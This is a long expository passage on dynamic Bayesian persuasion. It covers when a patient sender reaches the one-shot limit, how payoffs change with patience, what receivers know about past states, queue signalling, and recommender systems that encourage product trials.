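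In the market where a belief moves halfway towards 0.3 each period, ten periods of silence take a belief of 0.9 to within 0.001 of 0.3. At δ = 0.999, these ten periods change V by about 0.01 at most. V is also nearly the same at 0.3 and at beliefs very close to it, because a concave function that stays between 0 and 1 can be steep only near the ends of the range of beliefs. A very patient adviser therefore earns almost the same starting from 0.9 as from 0.3.

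Lehrer and Shaiderman prove that V(p) approaches the same number v∞ for every p if the state can get from any value to any other and does not follow a fixed cycle. Without these conditions, the starting belief can matter forever. For example, investors who are certain that a permanently bad venture is bad will never invest. If good and bad periods always alternate, a belief that starts at 0.5 stays there when the adviser reveals nothing, and the adviser earns 1 in every period. But if the first investor knows the state, all later investors know it too, and the adviser earns 1 only every other period.

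The drifted prior approaches the stationary belief, so v∞ cannot exceed cav u at the stationary belief.

### When a patient sender reaches the limit

In the market with a stationary belief of 0.3, the adviser keeps earning the limit of 0.6 because his posteriors of 0 and 0.5 drift to beliefs that he can split into 0 and 0.5 again. Lehrer and Shaiderman found the general condition under which a sender can keep doing this.

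Let L be a straight line that touches cav u at the stationary belief and is nowhere below cav u. (With three states L is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane.) Let A be the set of beliefs at which u touches L. In the running example, L is the line 2q and A consists of 0 and 0.5. A one-shot sender who starts at the stationary belief earns cav u if all his posteriors are in A, and less otherwise.

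A set C of beliefs is absorbing if the drift takes every belief in C to a weighted average of beliefs in C. By the theorem, v∞ equals cav u at the stationary belief if and only if A contains an absorbing set.

To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose that A contains an absorbing set C with finitely many members.

1. The stationary belief is an average of members of C. Take any belief in C and let it drift. After one period it is an average of members of C. Because drift is linear, the next belief is an average of drifted members, which are themselves averages of members, and so on. The belief approaches the stationary belief, and the averages of finitely many beliefs form a closed set, so the stationary belief is one of them.
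2. The sender can therefore split the stationary belief into members of C. Each of these posteriors drifts to an average of members of C, so he can split it into members of C again, in every period.
3. At all these posteriors, u equals the line. The average height of a straight line over several beliefs is its height at their average, and the posterior averages to the stationary belief in every period. His expected payoff in each period is therefore cav u at the stationary belief.

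No policy can earn more in any period, so this one is optimal for every δ, and patience makes no difference at the stationary belief. If C has infinitely many members, its averages may come arbitrarily close to the stationary belief without reaching it, which is enough because V is continuous there. From any other starting belief, a patient sender can wait until the belief has drifted close to the stationary one.

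The proof that the condition is necessary uses the sender's average payoff over a fixed number of periods. Suppose the limit is 0.8 but the sender can average at most 0.79 over ten periods, starting from the stationary belief. After those ten periods the receiver's belief may be anything, but its average is still the stationary belief. The value of the next ten periods is concave in the belief, so the sender can expect to average at most 0.79 over them too. The same holds for every later block of ten periods, so his average stays below 0.8 even over a million periods.

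So if v∞ equals the limit, the sender must be able to earn the limit in every period from the start. Lehrer and Shaiderman show that some policy then earns it forever. All of this policy's posteriors must lie in A, because any other posterior would lower the sender's payoff. Let C be the set of all posteriors the policy produces. If q is in C, the posteriors that follow it in the next period are also in C and their average is f(q), so C is absorbing.

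### Two peaks and an alternating state

Lehrer and Shaiderman illustrate the theorem with their two-peaked payoff function u, whose peaks are at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.75. The stationary belief is 0.5, where the one-shot value is 2/3. The line has height 0.5 + q/3 at belief q and touches u only at the two peaks. Neither peak is the stationary belief, so an absorbing set must contain both.

Suppose the drift multiplies a belief's distance from 0.5 by a factor r, so the state tends to persist if r is positive and to alternate if r is negative. The sender reaches the limit exactly when both peaks, 0.3 and 0.75, drift to beliefs between 0.3 and 0.75. The peak at 0.3 always does. The peak at 0.75 drifts to 0.5 + 0.25r, which is at least 0.3 if r is at least −0.8. The sender therefore reaches the limit if r is at least −0.8 and falls short otherwise.

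At r = −0.5, the beliefs 0.75 and 0.3 drift to 0.375 and 0.6. If the sender splits each into the two peaks again, he earns 0.625 starting from 0.375 and 0.7 starting from 0.6. These starting beliefs have probabilities 4/9 and 5/9, so his average payoff is again 2/3.

At r = −0.9, the belief 0.75 drifts to 0.275, which is outside the interval. Any split of 0.275 must include a belief of 0.275 or lower, where u is below the line. The sender does best by saying nothing and earning 0.55, compared with the line's height of 0.59 at that belief. His average payoff in the second period is 0.648 instead of 0.667. Even the best policy, the greedy one, averages only 0.647 in the long run.

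Messages can only spread beliefs out, and the sender relies on the drift to bring them back together. If the state tends to alternate, the drift also reverses beliefs, so the more optimistic a receiver is today, the more pessimistic she is tomorrow. When the reversal is strong enough, she becomes too pessimistic for the sender to persuade her without loss. At r = −0.9, he could avoid this by never raising the belief above 0.72, which drifts to 0.3, but he would then earn only 0.63.

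With two states, reversal is the only possible obstacle. If the state tends to persist, every belief moves part of the way towards the stationary belief and stays on the same side of it, so any two beliefs on opposite sides form an absorbing set for any u. This covers the wine seller of Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, since a belief that drifts continuously cannot jump to the other side. Her cutoffs, which depend on her patience, matter only if customers start above 0.5. Once their belief falls to 0.5, she keeps it between 0 and 0.5, and her long-run average is 0.6 at any discount rate.

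The adviser in the running example rarely has a problem either. If the stationary belief is 0.5 or more, he can eventually say nothing. If it is lower, he needs a belief of 0 to drift no higher than 0.5. In a two-state market, this condition can fail only if the stationary belief is between 1/3 and 1/2 and the state alternates strongly enough.

With three or more states, persistence is not enough for the sender to reach the limit for every u. Lehrer and Shaiderman prove that this happens only if the state changes through random shocks, as in the markets where Renault and colleagues found the greedy policy optimal from the stationary belief. In such markets, every belief drifts straight towards the stationary one, so any set of beliefs that averages to the stationary belief is absorbing.

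In other markets, the split of beliefs that earns the sender the most in one period can prevent him from earning as much in the next. Suppose the state stays the same with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 1. The sender earns 1 if the receiver is certain of state 1 or gives states 2 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each, and less at all other beliefs. At the stationary belief, which gives each state a probability of 1/3, he can earn 1 in a single period by splitting it into these two beliefs. But if the receiver becomes certain of state 1, the next period starts with a probability of 0.5 each for states 1 and 2. The sender cannot then earn 1 again for certain, because any mixture of his two beliefs that gives state 2 a positive probability also gives state 3 a positive probability.

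If the condition fails, finding the best policy for a patient sender and measuring how far he falls short remain open problems in general. The market in which a good period never follows another good one is an example where the condition fails and a myopic policy is still optimal, although Lehrer and Shaiderman say that the literature contains none. Its stationary belief is 0.4 and A consists of 0 and 0.5, but 0 drifts to 2/3, so the condition fails. The greedy policy is still optimal, as Renault and colleagues proved it always is with two states and two actions.

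### Starting from the stationary belief

In that market, the adviser's payoff from the stationary belief is 0.8 − 0.2δ/(3 − δ). The table compares it with his payoffs when the first investor already knows the state.

| First investor's belief | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (stationary) | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| 0 (certainly bad) | 0 | 0.400 | 0.643 | 0.694 | 0.700 |
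| 1 (certainly good) | 1 | 0.700 | 0.679 | 0.697 | 0.700 |
| 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.520 | 0.657 | 0.696 | 0.700 |

Shaiderman proves that the payoff from a stationary belief never rises with δ, for any payoff function and any Markov state. The payoff from other starting beliefs can rise, as the table shows for a belief of 0. So the result doesn't follow merely from the fact that an impatient sender doesn't care that his messages make later receivers harder to persuade, since that reasoning would apply to every starting belief.

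The proof replaces discounting with forgetting. Suppose first that the adviser doesn't discount and the game ends after each period with probability x. He reaches period t with probability (1 − x)ᵗ⁻¹, so his expected total is V/x, where V is his discounted payoff with δ = 1 − x.

Now suppose that the game continues, but that after each period all memory of past messages is erased with probability x. If the first investor started at the stationary belief, the next investor after an erasure also starts there, because that is still the belief of someone who has heard nothing. Each stretch between erasures lasts 1/x periods on average and is worth V/x to an adviser who treats it as a new game. His long-run average payoff is therefore V, evaluated at the stationary belief and again with δ = 1 − x.

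Shaiderman then adds an adversary who can also erase the investors' memory. Take any y greater than x.

- If the adversary erases with probability (y − x)/(1 − x) whenever chance does not, the total rate of erasure is y. The adviser then averages at most V at δ = 1 − y.
- The adviser can undo the adversary's erasures. He knows when they occur and how many periods have passed since chance last erased the memory. His policy would have produced some lottery over posteriors in the current period, and this lottery averages to the stationary belief. The investor now holds exactly that belief, so he can produce the lottery with one message. Whatever the adversary does, he averages at least V at δ = 1 − x.

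So V at δ = 1 − x is at most V at δ = 1 − y. For x = 0.1 and y = 0.5, the adversary erases with probability 4/9 whenever chance does not, so an adviser with δ = 0.9 earns no more than one with δ = 0.5. An impatient adviser is in the same position as a patient one whose audience often forgets. Forgetting helps the adviser because it removes the after-effects of his messages.

Shaiderman also reproduces an older argument by Sylvain Sorin for games with a fixed state, whose idea gives a shorter proof. A patient sender's valuation of a stream of payoffs is a weighted average of an impatient sender's valuations of the same stream starting at different dates. For example, the valuation at δ = 0.9 is 0.2 times the valuation at δ = 0.5 of the whole stream, plus 0.08 times its valuation from the second period on, plus 0.072 times its valuation from the third period on, and so on. The receiver's belief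 averages to the stationary belief at every date, and V is concave, so each of the impatient valuations is at most V at the stationary belief with δ = 0.5, and therefore so is their weighted average.

### How quickly the payoffs converge

Shaiderman shows that if the state can get from any value to any other and does not follow a fixed cycle, the gap between V and v∞ is at most of order (1 − δ) log(1/(1 − δ)). As δ approaches 1, this bound shrinks faster than (1 − δ)^α for every α below 1. The logarithm appears because a belief takes about log(1/(1 − δ)) periods to drift to within 1 − δ of the stationary belief, and each of these periods can change V by about 1 − δ.

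The proof also requires an estimate of v∞. The first row of the table never rises and the last row never falls, so v∞ lies between them. Both rows are averages of V over beliefs that soon become close, so the gap between the rows shrinks at the same rate.

For Aumann and Maschler's games with a fixed state, the known bound is of order √(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9999, leaving out constants, that is 0.01, while Shaiderman's bound is about 0.001. He doesn't know whether his bound is the best possible. In the market from the table, the payoff from the stationary belief converges faster than his bound guarantees. The gap is 0.3(1 − δ)/(3 − δ), or about 0.15(1 − δ) when δ is close to 1.

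### Starting from other beliefs

The last row of the table gives the adviser's average payoff when his first investor knows the state, which is bad with probability 0.6 and good with probability 0.4, as in the stationary distribution. This average rises with his patience. Lehrer and Shaiderman prove that it never falls as δ rises, for any payoff function, if the state can get from any value to any other.

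They obtained the result from their model of leaks, which occur with probability x after each period. In the market from the table, an investor who arrives after a leak starts at 0 if the last period was good and at 2/3 if it was bad. Since a very patient adviser acts between leaks as if his discount factor were 1 − x, and leaks find the market good 40 percent of the time, his long-run average is

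0.4 × V(0) + 0.6 × V(2/3), calculated with δ = 1 − x.

The sender averages 0.70 without leaks, 0.686 if a tenth of all periods leak, 0.64 if half of them do and 0.60 if all of them do.

More frequent leaks never help the adviser, because he could create them himself. If the state has not leaked, he can announce it with probability (y − x)/(1 − x), which raises the total rate of leaks from x to a higher rate y. His best long-run average at rate x is therefore at least as high as at rate y. A lower x corresponds to a higher δ in the formula, so the weighted average of V(0) and V(2/3) never falls with δ. The same then holds for the last row of the table, which Lehrer and Shaiderman cover with a more general version of the argument.

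After an erasure, the investor knows only the long-run odds, and the adviser still has all his information to use. After a leak, the adviser has no advantage and regains one only as the state changes unseen. An adviser who starts from the stationary belief therefore has his best prospects at the beginning. If his first investor knows the state, he has to wait for those prospects, so patience helps him on average across the starting beliefs. It need not help from each one. In the table, the payoff from a belief of 1 first falls and then rises as patience increases.

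In the more general version, a leak reveals only part of the truth, by moving the receiver to one of several fixed beliefs. There must be as many of these beliefs as there are states, none may be a weighted average of the others, and every belief must drift to a weighted average of them. In the market from the table, all beliefs drift to somewhere between 0 and 2/3, so 0 and 0.8 would do. If the fixed beliefs are weighted so that they average to the stationary belief, the average of V over them, with the same weights, never falls as δ rises. So for any two discount factors, the more patient sender earns at least as much as the less patient one from infinitely many starting beliefs.

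The payoff from a single starting belief can also rise and then fall as δ increases. In an example by Lehrer and Shaiderman, the stationary belief is 0.25. If the receiver starts at 0.9, the sender earns 0.73 at δ = 0, 0.75 at δ = 0.5 and 0.51 in the limit as δ approaches 1. If the receiver starts at 0.1, the sender earns 0.21, 0.33 and 0.51. With weights of 0.1875 on 0.9 and 0.8125 on 0.1, the starting beliefs average to 0.25 and the sender's average payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.41 and then to 0.51.

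## What receivers know about the past

In most of the models so far, the state changed independently of receivers' actions. If their actions affect the state, the adviser's policy also changes the odds of each state for later investors. An investor who knows the policy takes this into account, so her prior depends on it. The adviser's payoff then depends on how much she knows about earlier periods.

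### Beliefs fixed from outside

In some models, actions change a state without this complication. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, the sender and receiver both see the state that the receiver's action changes. Only the sender sees a second quantity, which is drawn anew each period from a known distribution. For example, a navigation app and a driver both know her location, which changes with each turn she takes, but only the app knows how congested the roads ahead are. What the app told her at the last junction doesn't affect her prior at the next one.

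Suppose a new venture arrives every period and is good with probability 0.3. Everyone can see whether the market is quiet or busy. The adviser's fee is 1 in a quiet market and 0.2 in a busy one. The market is busy next period if the current investor invests, and quiet otherwise. The adviser could persuade each investor with probability 0.6. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, he does better to persuade only in quiet markets and say nothing in busy ones, because a fee of 0.2 is not worth another busy period. Starting from a quiet market, his discounted average payoff is 0.39, compared with 0.34 if he persuades as often as he can.

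The Bellman equation for such a problem has one unknown for each public state, the sender's value from that state on. In each state, the sender chooses among all the rules that satisfy the obedience constraints. A linear programme finds the smallest values that are at least as high as what any of these rules would earn. Each rule gives one constraint, and there are infinitely many rules, but a second, small linear programme finds the rule whose constraint the current guess violates most, which is enough to solve the whole problem quickly. *Sequential Information Design* (2022) studies a related model with a fixed number of periods, in which the prior and the payoffs may vary.

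A receiver who plans ahead makes the problem much harder. In one example from *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, the sender wants the receiver to move from a first place to a second and then to a third. He attracts her to the second place by telling her the truth at the first. If she considers only the present, she then moves on, and he earns 6. If she is far-sighted, she keeps going back to the first place for more information, and he earns only 4/3. He can do better with a far-sighted receiver by giving her good advice 10 percent of the time and random advice otherwise, which is still enough to attract her.

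The proof that the general problem is hard uses the same temptation. Suppose some towns on a map are joined by roads. The sender can offer information in any town, and he earns a fee when a visitor uses it and then goes home. If a neighbouring town also offers good information, she travels on instead. He therefore wants to offer information in as many towns as possible without choosing two neighbours. This is the maximum independent set problem. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best payoff on every map with n towns.

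This result applies to rules that use only the current state or a fixed number of past periods. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (2023) instead uses rules that depend on the whole history but summarize it as a promise about the receiver's future rewards. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem in which actions affect how a Markov state changes.) The same kind of promise appeared earlier in the Bellman equation for a returning receiver.

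### Beliefs that depend on the policy

In the model of Iyer and colleagues, the receiver does not see the state that her action changes. Zu's thesis, *Leveraging Robustness for Information Design in Uncertain Environments*, contains a later version of the model and illustrates it with Uber's airport queues. A driver elsewhere in the city cannot see how many others are waiting at the airport, but the app tells her whether the expected wait is short, medium or long. If she goes, she makes the queue longer for the next driver.

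Let p(ω′ | ω, a) be the probability that the next state is ω′ when the current state is ω and the receiver chooses action a. Iyer and colleagues compare three assumptions about what a receiver knows when she arrives.

- **Full history.** She knows every earlier state and action. Since the state is Markov, only the last state and action matter to her, and her prior is p(· | ω, a).
- **No history.** She knows the sender's rule but nothing about what has happened. Her prior is the long-run share of periods that the market spends in each state when everyone follows the rule.
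- **History with a lag.** She knows every state and action except those of the last ℓ periods. With ℓ = 0, this is full history.

The receiver's prior depends on the policy in the second and third cases. In the first, the policy affects only which priors occur and how often. Full history also gives receivers more information than the public memory of the earlier sections, where they remembered messages but not states, and it amounts to a leak of the state after every period.

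If drivers have only scattered information that is at least ℓ periods old, the platform can earn at least as much as in the lagged model, where drivers know everything up to ℓ periods ago.

Iyer and colleagues use the long-run average payoff because discounting would give early periods more weight in the sender's payoff, while the receivers' beliefs would still reflect long-run averages. The best rule might then have to change over time.

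### The sender's problem as a linear programme

The first case is receivers who know nothing of the past. Let z(ω, a) be the share of periods in which the state is ω and the sender recommends a. As before, r(ω, a) is the receiver's payoff, and v(ω, a) is now the sender's. The sender maximises the sum of z(ω, a) v(ω, a) over all states and actions, subject to three kinds of constraint.

1. Σ z(ω, a) [r(ω, a) − r(ω, b)] ≥ 0 for all actions a and b, summing over the states. This is the obedience constraint.
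2. Σ z(ω′, a) = Σ z(ω, a) p(ω′ | ω, a) for every state ω′. The left side sums over actions and gives the share of periods spent in ω′. The right side sums over states and actions and gives the share of periods after which the market moves to ω′. In the long run, these must be equal.
3. The shares are not negative and add up to one.

From the solution, the sender recommends a in state ω with probability z(ω, a) / Σ z(ω, b), summing over the actions b.

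The second constraint distinguishes this programme from the one-shot problem, where the prior fixes the share of each state. Here the sender chooses the shares together with his rule, provided the receivers' actions would keep those shares constant. If actions do not affect the state, only the stationary distribution satisfies the constraint, and the programme becomes the one-shot problem with that distribution as the prior.

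When receivers know nothing about the past, the best rule uses only the current state. For any rule that also uses past data, there is a rule that uses only the current state and recommends each action in each state with the same long-run frequency. A receiver has the same beliefs under both rules, so she follows both, and the sender's payoff is the same.

When receivers see the full history, the best rule depends on the current state and on the previous period's state and action. The sender must account for that last pair because the receiver's prior depends on it, but by the same argument he can average over everything older. The shares become z(x, ω, a), where x is the previous pair, and each x has its own obedience constraint. With ten states and five actions, the programme has 2,500 variables instead of 50, but a computer can still solve it easily.

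### The less receivers know, the more the sender earns

Iyer and colleagues prove that the sender's best payoff is lowest when receivers see the full history, never falls as the lag in what they see grows, and is highest when they see no history.

Receivers who see the past with a lag will obey any rule that receivers with full history obey. If the sender also told a lagged receiver what happened in the missing periods, she would know as much as a receiver with full history and would follow the recommendation. Since following it is best whatever the missing periods contained, it is also best on average, so she follows it without being told. The same argument shows that a rule that works with a short lag works with a longer one, and that a rule that works with any lag works when receivers see no history. As receivers know less, the sender can choose from a larger set of rules, so he cannot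 do worse.

The difference can be large. Iyer and colleagues give an example that fits the adviser and his investors. The investor invests if the probability of a good market is at least 0.5, and the adviser earns 1 each time. If she stays out, the market remains as it is with probability 0.8. If she invests, it switches with probability 0.8 and stays the same with probability 0.2. (The 2023 paper misprints the last number as 0.8, and Zu gives it correctly.)

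If investors know nothing about the past, the adviser can recommend investing every time. The market then switches in four periods out of five and is good half the time. Each investor's prior is therefore 0.5, just enough for her to invest, and the adviser earns 1 in every period.

Now suppose each investor knows the whole past. The table gives her prior.

| Last period's market | Last investor's action | Probability that the market is good now |
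|---|---|---|
| Good | Invested | 0.2 |
| Good | Stayed out | 0.8 |
| Bad | Invested | 0.8 |
| Bad | Stayed out | 0.2 |

The prior is 0.8 exactly when the last investor made a mistake, by investing in a bad market or staying out of a good one. An investor who ignores the adviser can limit her risk of a mistake to 0.2 by investing when the prior is 0.8 and staying out when it is 0.2. She will follow advice only if it makes her wrong no more often than that, so the prior is 0.8 in at most a fifth of all periods.

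At a belief of 0.8, the adviser earns at most 1. At 0.2, he can persuade the investor with probability at most 0.4, which the one-shot rule achieves. His average is therefore at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. The greedy policy reaches this limit. Under it, the adviser says nothing at 0.8, and the investor is wrong with probability 0.2. At 0.2, he recommends every good market and a quarter of the bad ones, so she is again wrong with probability 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2.

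If he told these investors the truth, nobody would ever make a mistake, the prior would always be 0.2, and he would earn only 0.2.

### When knowledge of the past costs him nothing

In some markets the adviser earns the same whatever investors know about the past. This happens when he can give fully informed investors the same posteriors, in the same long-run shares, as his best rule creates when investors know nothing. Zu shows that he can do this exactly when two conditions hold. First, every prior that a fully informed investor could have must be a weighted average of those posteriors. Second, he must be able to split the priors into the posteriors so that each posterior stays as frequent as before. The second condition holds automatically if no posterior is a combination of the others, as is always the case with two states and two different posteriors.

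The running market from earlier sections, where actions have no effect, fails the test. With no history, the adviser's posteriors are 0 and 0.5, but a fully informed investor may have a prior of 0.65, above both. The adviser therefore earns 0.51, the same as after a leak, rather than 0.6. If the market instead stayed good with probability 0.44 and turned from bad to good with probability 0.24, the informed investor's prior would be 0.44 or 0.24, and she would invest with probability 0.88 or 0.48. This averages 0.6, the same as with no history.

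This condition resembles Lehrer and Shaiderman's absorbing sets but is harder to satisfy. They required the drift to keep the sender's posteriors within reach of each other. Here the beliefs of someone who has just seen the state must also stay within reach, and those are the most extreme beliefs that any outside information could produce.

### Old news

Between the two extremes, even the form of the best policy is unknown. For example, each investor might see the whole history except the last period, and so not know what the previous investor did.

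The sender might try a rule that uses the last two periods. But today's investor has to work out what the last investor probably did, and the last recommendation depended partly on what happened three periods ago. Today's investor knows what happened then, so her belief depends on it even though today's recommendation does not. If the rule looks back three periods, her belief depends on the fourth, and so on. Iyer and colleagues do not know how much memory the best rule needs, or whether a best rule with finite memory exists.

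They therefore fix how far back the rule may look, and the programme is then no longer linear. If the rule must ignore an earlier event, A or B, that the investor knows about, the programme needs a constraint that the sender recommends each action with the same frequency after A as after B. Each frequency is one share divided by another, so clearing the fractions leaves products of two unknown shares, which make the programme bilinear.

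In a linear programme, the average of two solutions that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them, and efficient methods rely on this. Here the average can violate the constraints. Suppose that in one solution A happens 10 percent of the time, B happens 90 percent of the time, and the sender always recommends investing. In another, the shares are reversed and he never recommends it. Both solutions treat A and B alike, but their average does not. In the average, A and B each happen half of the time, and he recommends investing in 10 percent of the periods after A and 90 percent of those after B.

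The programme also grows quickly with the length of memory. In the two-state example, each additional period of memory quadruples the number of variables, from 16 with no memory to 16,384 with five periods. Zu solved it numerically for a lag of one.

| Past periods that the rule uses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's payoff | 0.576 | 0.772 | 0.799 | 0.808 | 0.811 | 0.821 |

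Hiding a single period from investors thus raises his payoff from 0.52 to at least 0.82. The last step in the table adds more than the two before it, so it is hard to tell where the numbers will settle.

The best rule without memory recommends investing in about 79 percent of good markets and 43 percent of bad ones. The adviser keeps some investors out of good markets, even though he earns a fee on every investment, because a good market probably remains good if an investor stays out, and the next investor is then easier to persuade. Without memory, he cannot adjust his advice to each investor's prior, so his rule has to convince the most pessimistic investor.

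### A safety margin

When the lag is long, the sender can avoid the bilinear problem and still earn nearly as much as if receivers saw no history. Past information becomes less useful as the state changes, so an investor who sees it after a long lag has almost the same prior as one who sees none. A rule that ignores the past will convince her if it would convince anyone whose prior is close enough to the long-run shares.

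The rule that is best when receivers see no history usually lacks this margin. In the two-state example, the adviser always recommends investing, and investors are exactly indifferent at a prior of 0.5. If they see the past with a lag of ℓ periods, their priors differ from 0.5 by 0.3 × 0.6^ℓ. With a lag of five periods, the prior is about 0.48 or 0.52, and the investor refuses when it is 0.48. A longer lag makes the difference smaller, but it never reaches zero.

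Suppose he recommends every good market but only 84 percent of bad ones. The market is then good 47 percent of the time, and with a lag of five periods, no investor's prior is below 0.457. After a recommendation, even the most pessimistic investor has a posterior just above 0.5, so everyone follows it and he earns 0.91. With a lag of ten, he can recommend 97 percent of bad markets and earn 0.98.

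Iyer and colleagues show how to build such a rule whenever each action is clearly best for the receiver at some beliefs. They start from the best rule with no history and move each posterior a little towards a belief at which the recommended action is clearly best.

The new posteriors also have to be possible in the long run. In the one-shot problem, posteriors must average to the prior, but here the prior depends on the rule. Instead, the average posterior must stay the same after the receivers act and the state moves. To restore this balance, the sender sometimes reveals the state. The loss is proportional to the margin, and the margin he needs shrinks exponentially as the lag grows. Zu uses the same kind of margin for a sender who does not know the odds.

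### Advice about a queue

*Optimal Signaling Mechanisms in Unobservable Queues* (Lingenbrink and Iyer, 2019) studies a provider who sells a service at a fixed price to customers who arrive at random and dislike waiting. Only the provider can see the queue, and she chooses what to tell customers. The state is the length of the queue, which grows with each customer who joins. Customers know nothing about the past, so their prior is the long-run distribution of queue lengths, which depends on what the provider tells them. The provider's best policy is a threshold rule.

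Suppose that, on average, one customer arrives per minute and each service takes one minute. A customer joins the queue if she expects to spend at most three minutes in it, including her own service. With n people ahead of her, she expects to spend n + 1 minutes.

| What customers learn | When they join | Customers served per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Two thirds of the time, at random | 0.67 |
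| The length of the queue | When at most two people are ahead | 0.75 |
| "Join" or "leave" | When at most four people are ahead | 0.83 |

If customers learn nothing, they cannot all join, because the queue would grow without limit. They join just often enough for the average visit to last three minutes. If they see the queue, they leave whenever three people are ahead, which happens a quarter of the time.

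Under the best advice, the provider says "join" whenever fewer than five people are there. The six queue lengths, from zero to five, are then equally common. A customer who hears "join" is equally likely to have zero, one, two, three or four people ahead of her, so she expects to spend three minutes. She gains two minutes if nobody is ahead of her and one minute if one person is, and she loses one minute if three people are ahead and two if four are. The provider uses the short queues to make up for the long ones, as the adviser uses good ventures to make up for bad ones. The provider loses only one customer in six.

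When fewer customers arrive, she doesn't need to advise anyone. At 0.6 customers per minute, everyone joins without information, because the average visit lasts only 2.5 minutes. Showing them the queue would reduce sales to 0.54 per minute. In general, according to *Strategic customer behavior in a queueing system with alternating information structure* (2019), a provider who must either show or hide the queue attracts more customers by hiding it when the arrival rate is below a certain threshold and by showing it when the rate is above that threshold. In this example, the threshold is about 0.81 per minute.

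*Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) considers customers who also dislike not knowing how long they will wait. Under the best policy, customers again join when the queue is below a certain length and leave when it is above it. This threshold does not determine what the provider should tell them, because someone who dislikes uncertainty may refuse a plain "join" that covers every queue from zero to four people, just as the anxious investor sold her shares when the adviser merged two truthful messages into one.

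The threshold of five also depends on customers knowing nothing about the past. A customer who saw five people in the queue a moment ago and now hears "join" can infer that about four are ahead of her. She expects to spend five minutes, so she leaves. Uber drivers who have just come from the airport are in the same position. If they were last there some hours ago, a somewhat lower threshold may be enough to persuade them.

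## A sender who learns the state along the way

In the models so far, the sender could learn the state before he had to speak. But when a restaurant, a drug or a route across town is new, nobody knows at first whether it is any good, and the sender finds out only over time. In some models he learns only from receivers who try it, and in others he gets information whatever they do. The state never changes in these models, so a sender who knew it from the start and cared only about adoption could send one message and then stay silent.

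### Getting someone to try

Suppose a product is good with probability 0.4. Like the adviser's investors, buyers gain 1 if it is good and lose 1 if it is bad, so they buy only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.5. Left to themselves, they never buy, and nobody finds out whether the product is good. A platform that cares about all receivers together would accept a few losses to find out. A receiver who buys it untested loses 0.2 on average, but if the product turns out to be good, every later receiver gains 1.

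The platform cannot order anyone to buy. Suppose its research has revealed, with probability 0.1, whether the product is good. Receivers know this probability but not the result. The platform then knows that the product is good with probability 0.04, knows that it is bad with probability 0.06, and has learned nothing with probability 0.9. It always recommends a product it knows to be good, and it recommends one whose quality it doesn't know with probability α. A receiver who follows the advice gains 1 in the first case, which adds 0.04 to her expected payoff, and loses 0.2 on average in the second, which subtracts 0.9 × α × 0.2. She is willing to buy if α is at most 2(0.1)/0.9, or about 0.22.

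If she knew that the product was untested, she would refuse. She buys because the recommendation doesn't reveal its reason.

If the platform knows the truth with probability k, the same calculation gives a limit of 2k/(1 − k), which rises as the platform learns. Suppose each purchase of the untested product reveals the truth with probability 0.25, since most buyers never write a review. Each receiver sees only her own recommendation and knows her place in the queue.

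| Receiver | Probability that the platform knows the truth | Highest rate of recommending an untested product | Probability that she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |

Once the platform knows the truth with probability 1/3, it can recommend the product to everyone unless it knows that the product is bad. The first three receivers gain nothing on average, because the platform uses all the value of its knowledge to get the product tested. The fifth gains 0.10, and the average gain of later receivers approaches 0.4. If the platform had known nothing at the start, it could never have recommended an untested product.

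### When only good news arrives

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, study this problem in continuous time, with films and songs in mind. Receivers arrive in a steady stream. A good product is worth 1 to them and a bad one 0, and consuming either costs c, which may be only time. The platform maximises receivers' total discounted welfare. It can find proof that the product is good, but not that it is bad. If the product is good, proof arrives at rate λ(ρ + α), where α is the share of current receivers who consume it and ρ measures the platform's own research.

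As long as no proof arrives, the platform's belief p falls below the prior p₀. The highest share of receivers to whom it can recommend the unproven product is then

α = (1 − c)(p₀ − p) / [(1 − p₀)(c − p)], for p₀ below c.

At the launch p equals p₀, and the share is zero. With a prior of 0.4 and a cost of 0.5, the share is 0.17 when the belief has fallen to 0.375. A platform holds that belief if its research had a 0.1 chance of proving a good product good but found nothing. The limit in the earlier example was 0.22, because the platform there could also learn that the product was bad, so finding nothing did not lower its belief. As p falls towards zero, the share approaches 2/3, the rate at which the adviser in the one-shot problem would recommend bad ventures if the prior were 0.4.

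The platform does not go on for ever. One more receiver who tries the product loses c − p on average. If the product is good, her purchase may produce the proof, from which all later receivers benefit, although research might have found it anyway. The loss and the benefit are equal at

p* = c(ρ + r/λ) / (1 − c + ρ + r/λ),

where r is the discount rate. Below p*, the platform stops recommending the product unless it finds proof. Che and Hörner show that it would stop at the same belief if it could simply order receivers to consume.

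If λ is 1 per month, ρ is 0.1 and r is 0.1 per month, then p* is 1/7. The share of receivers who get an unfounded recommendation rises from zero to 0.42 after 1.4 months and 0.60 after 2.9 months, then drops to zero. A platform that could order receivers to try the product would have everyone try it, and its belief would reach p* in 1.3 months. At that belief, a quarter of good products are still unproven, and only the platform's own research can then prove that they are good.

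Research therefore has two benefits. It finds some good products directly, and it makes recommendations of unproven products believable, which leads to more trials and makes later recommendations even more believable. Che and Hörner mention the music service Pandora, which hires musicologists to classify songs.

Hiding the reason helps even when receivers would try the product unprompted. If the prior were 0.6, a fully transparent platform would lose its customers once its belief fell to 0.5. If the platform instead recommended the product to everyone until its belief reached 1/7, receivers would learn nothing from the recommendation, so their belief would stay at 0.6 and they would keep buying.

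The policy requires the platform to know what the product costs each receiver. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and only the receivers know them, the platform does best by disclosing everything it knows.

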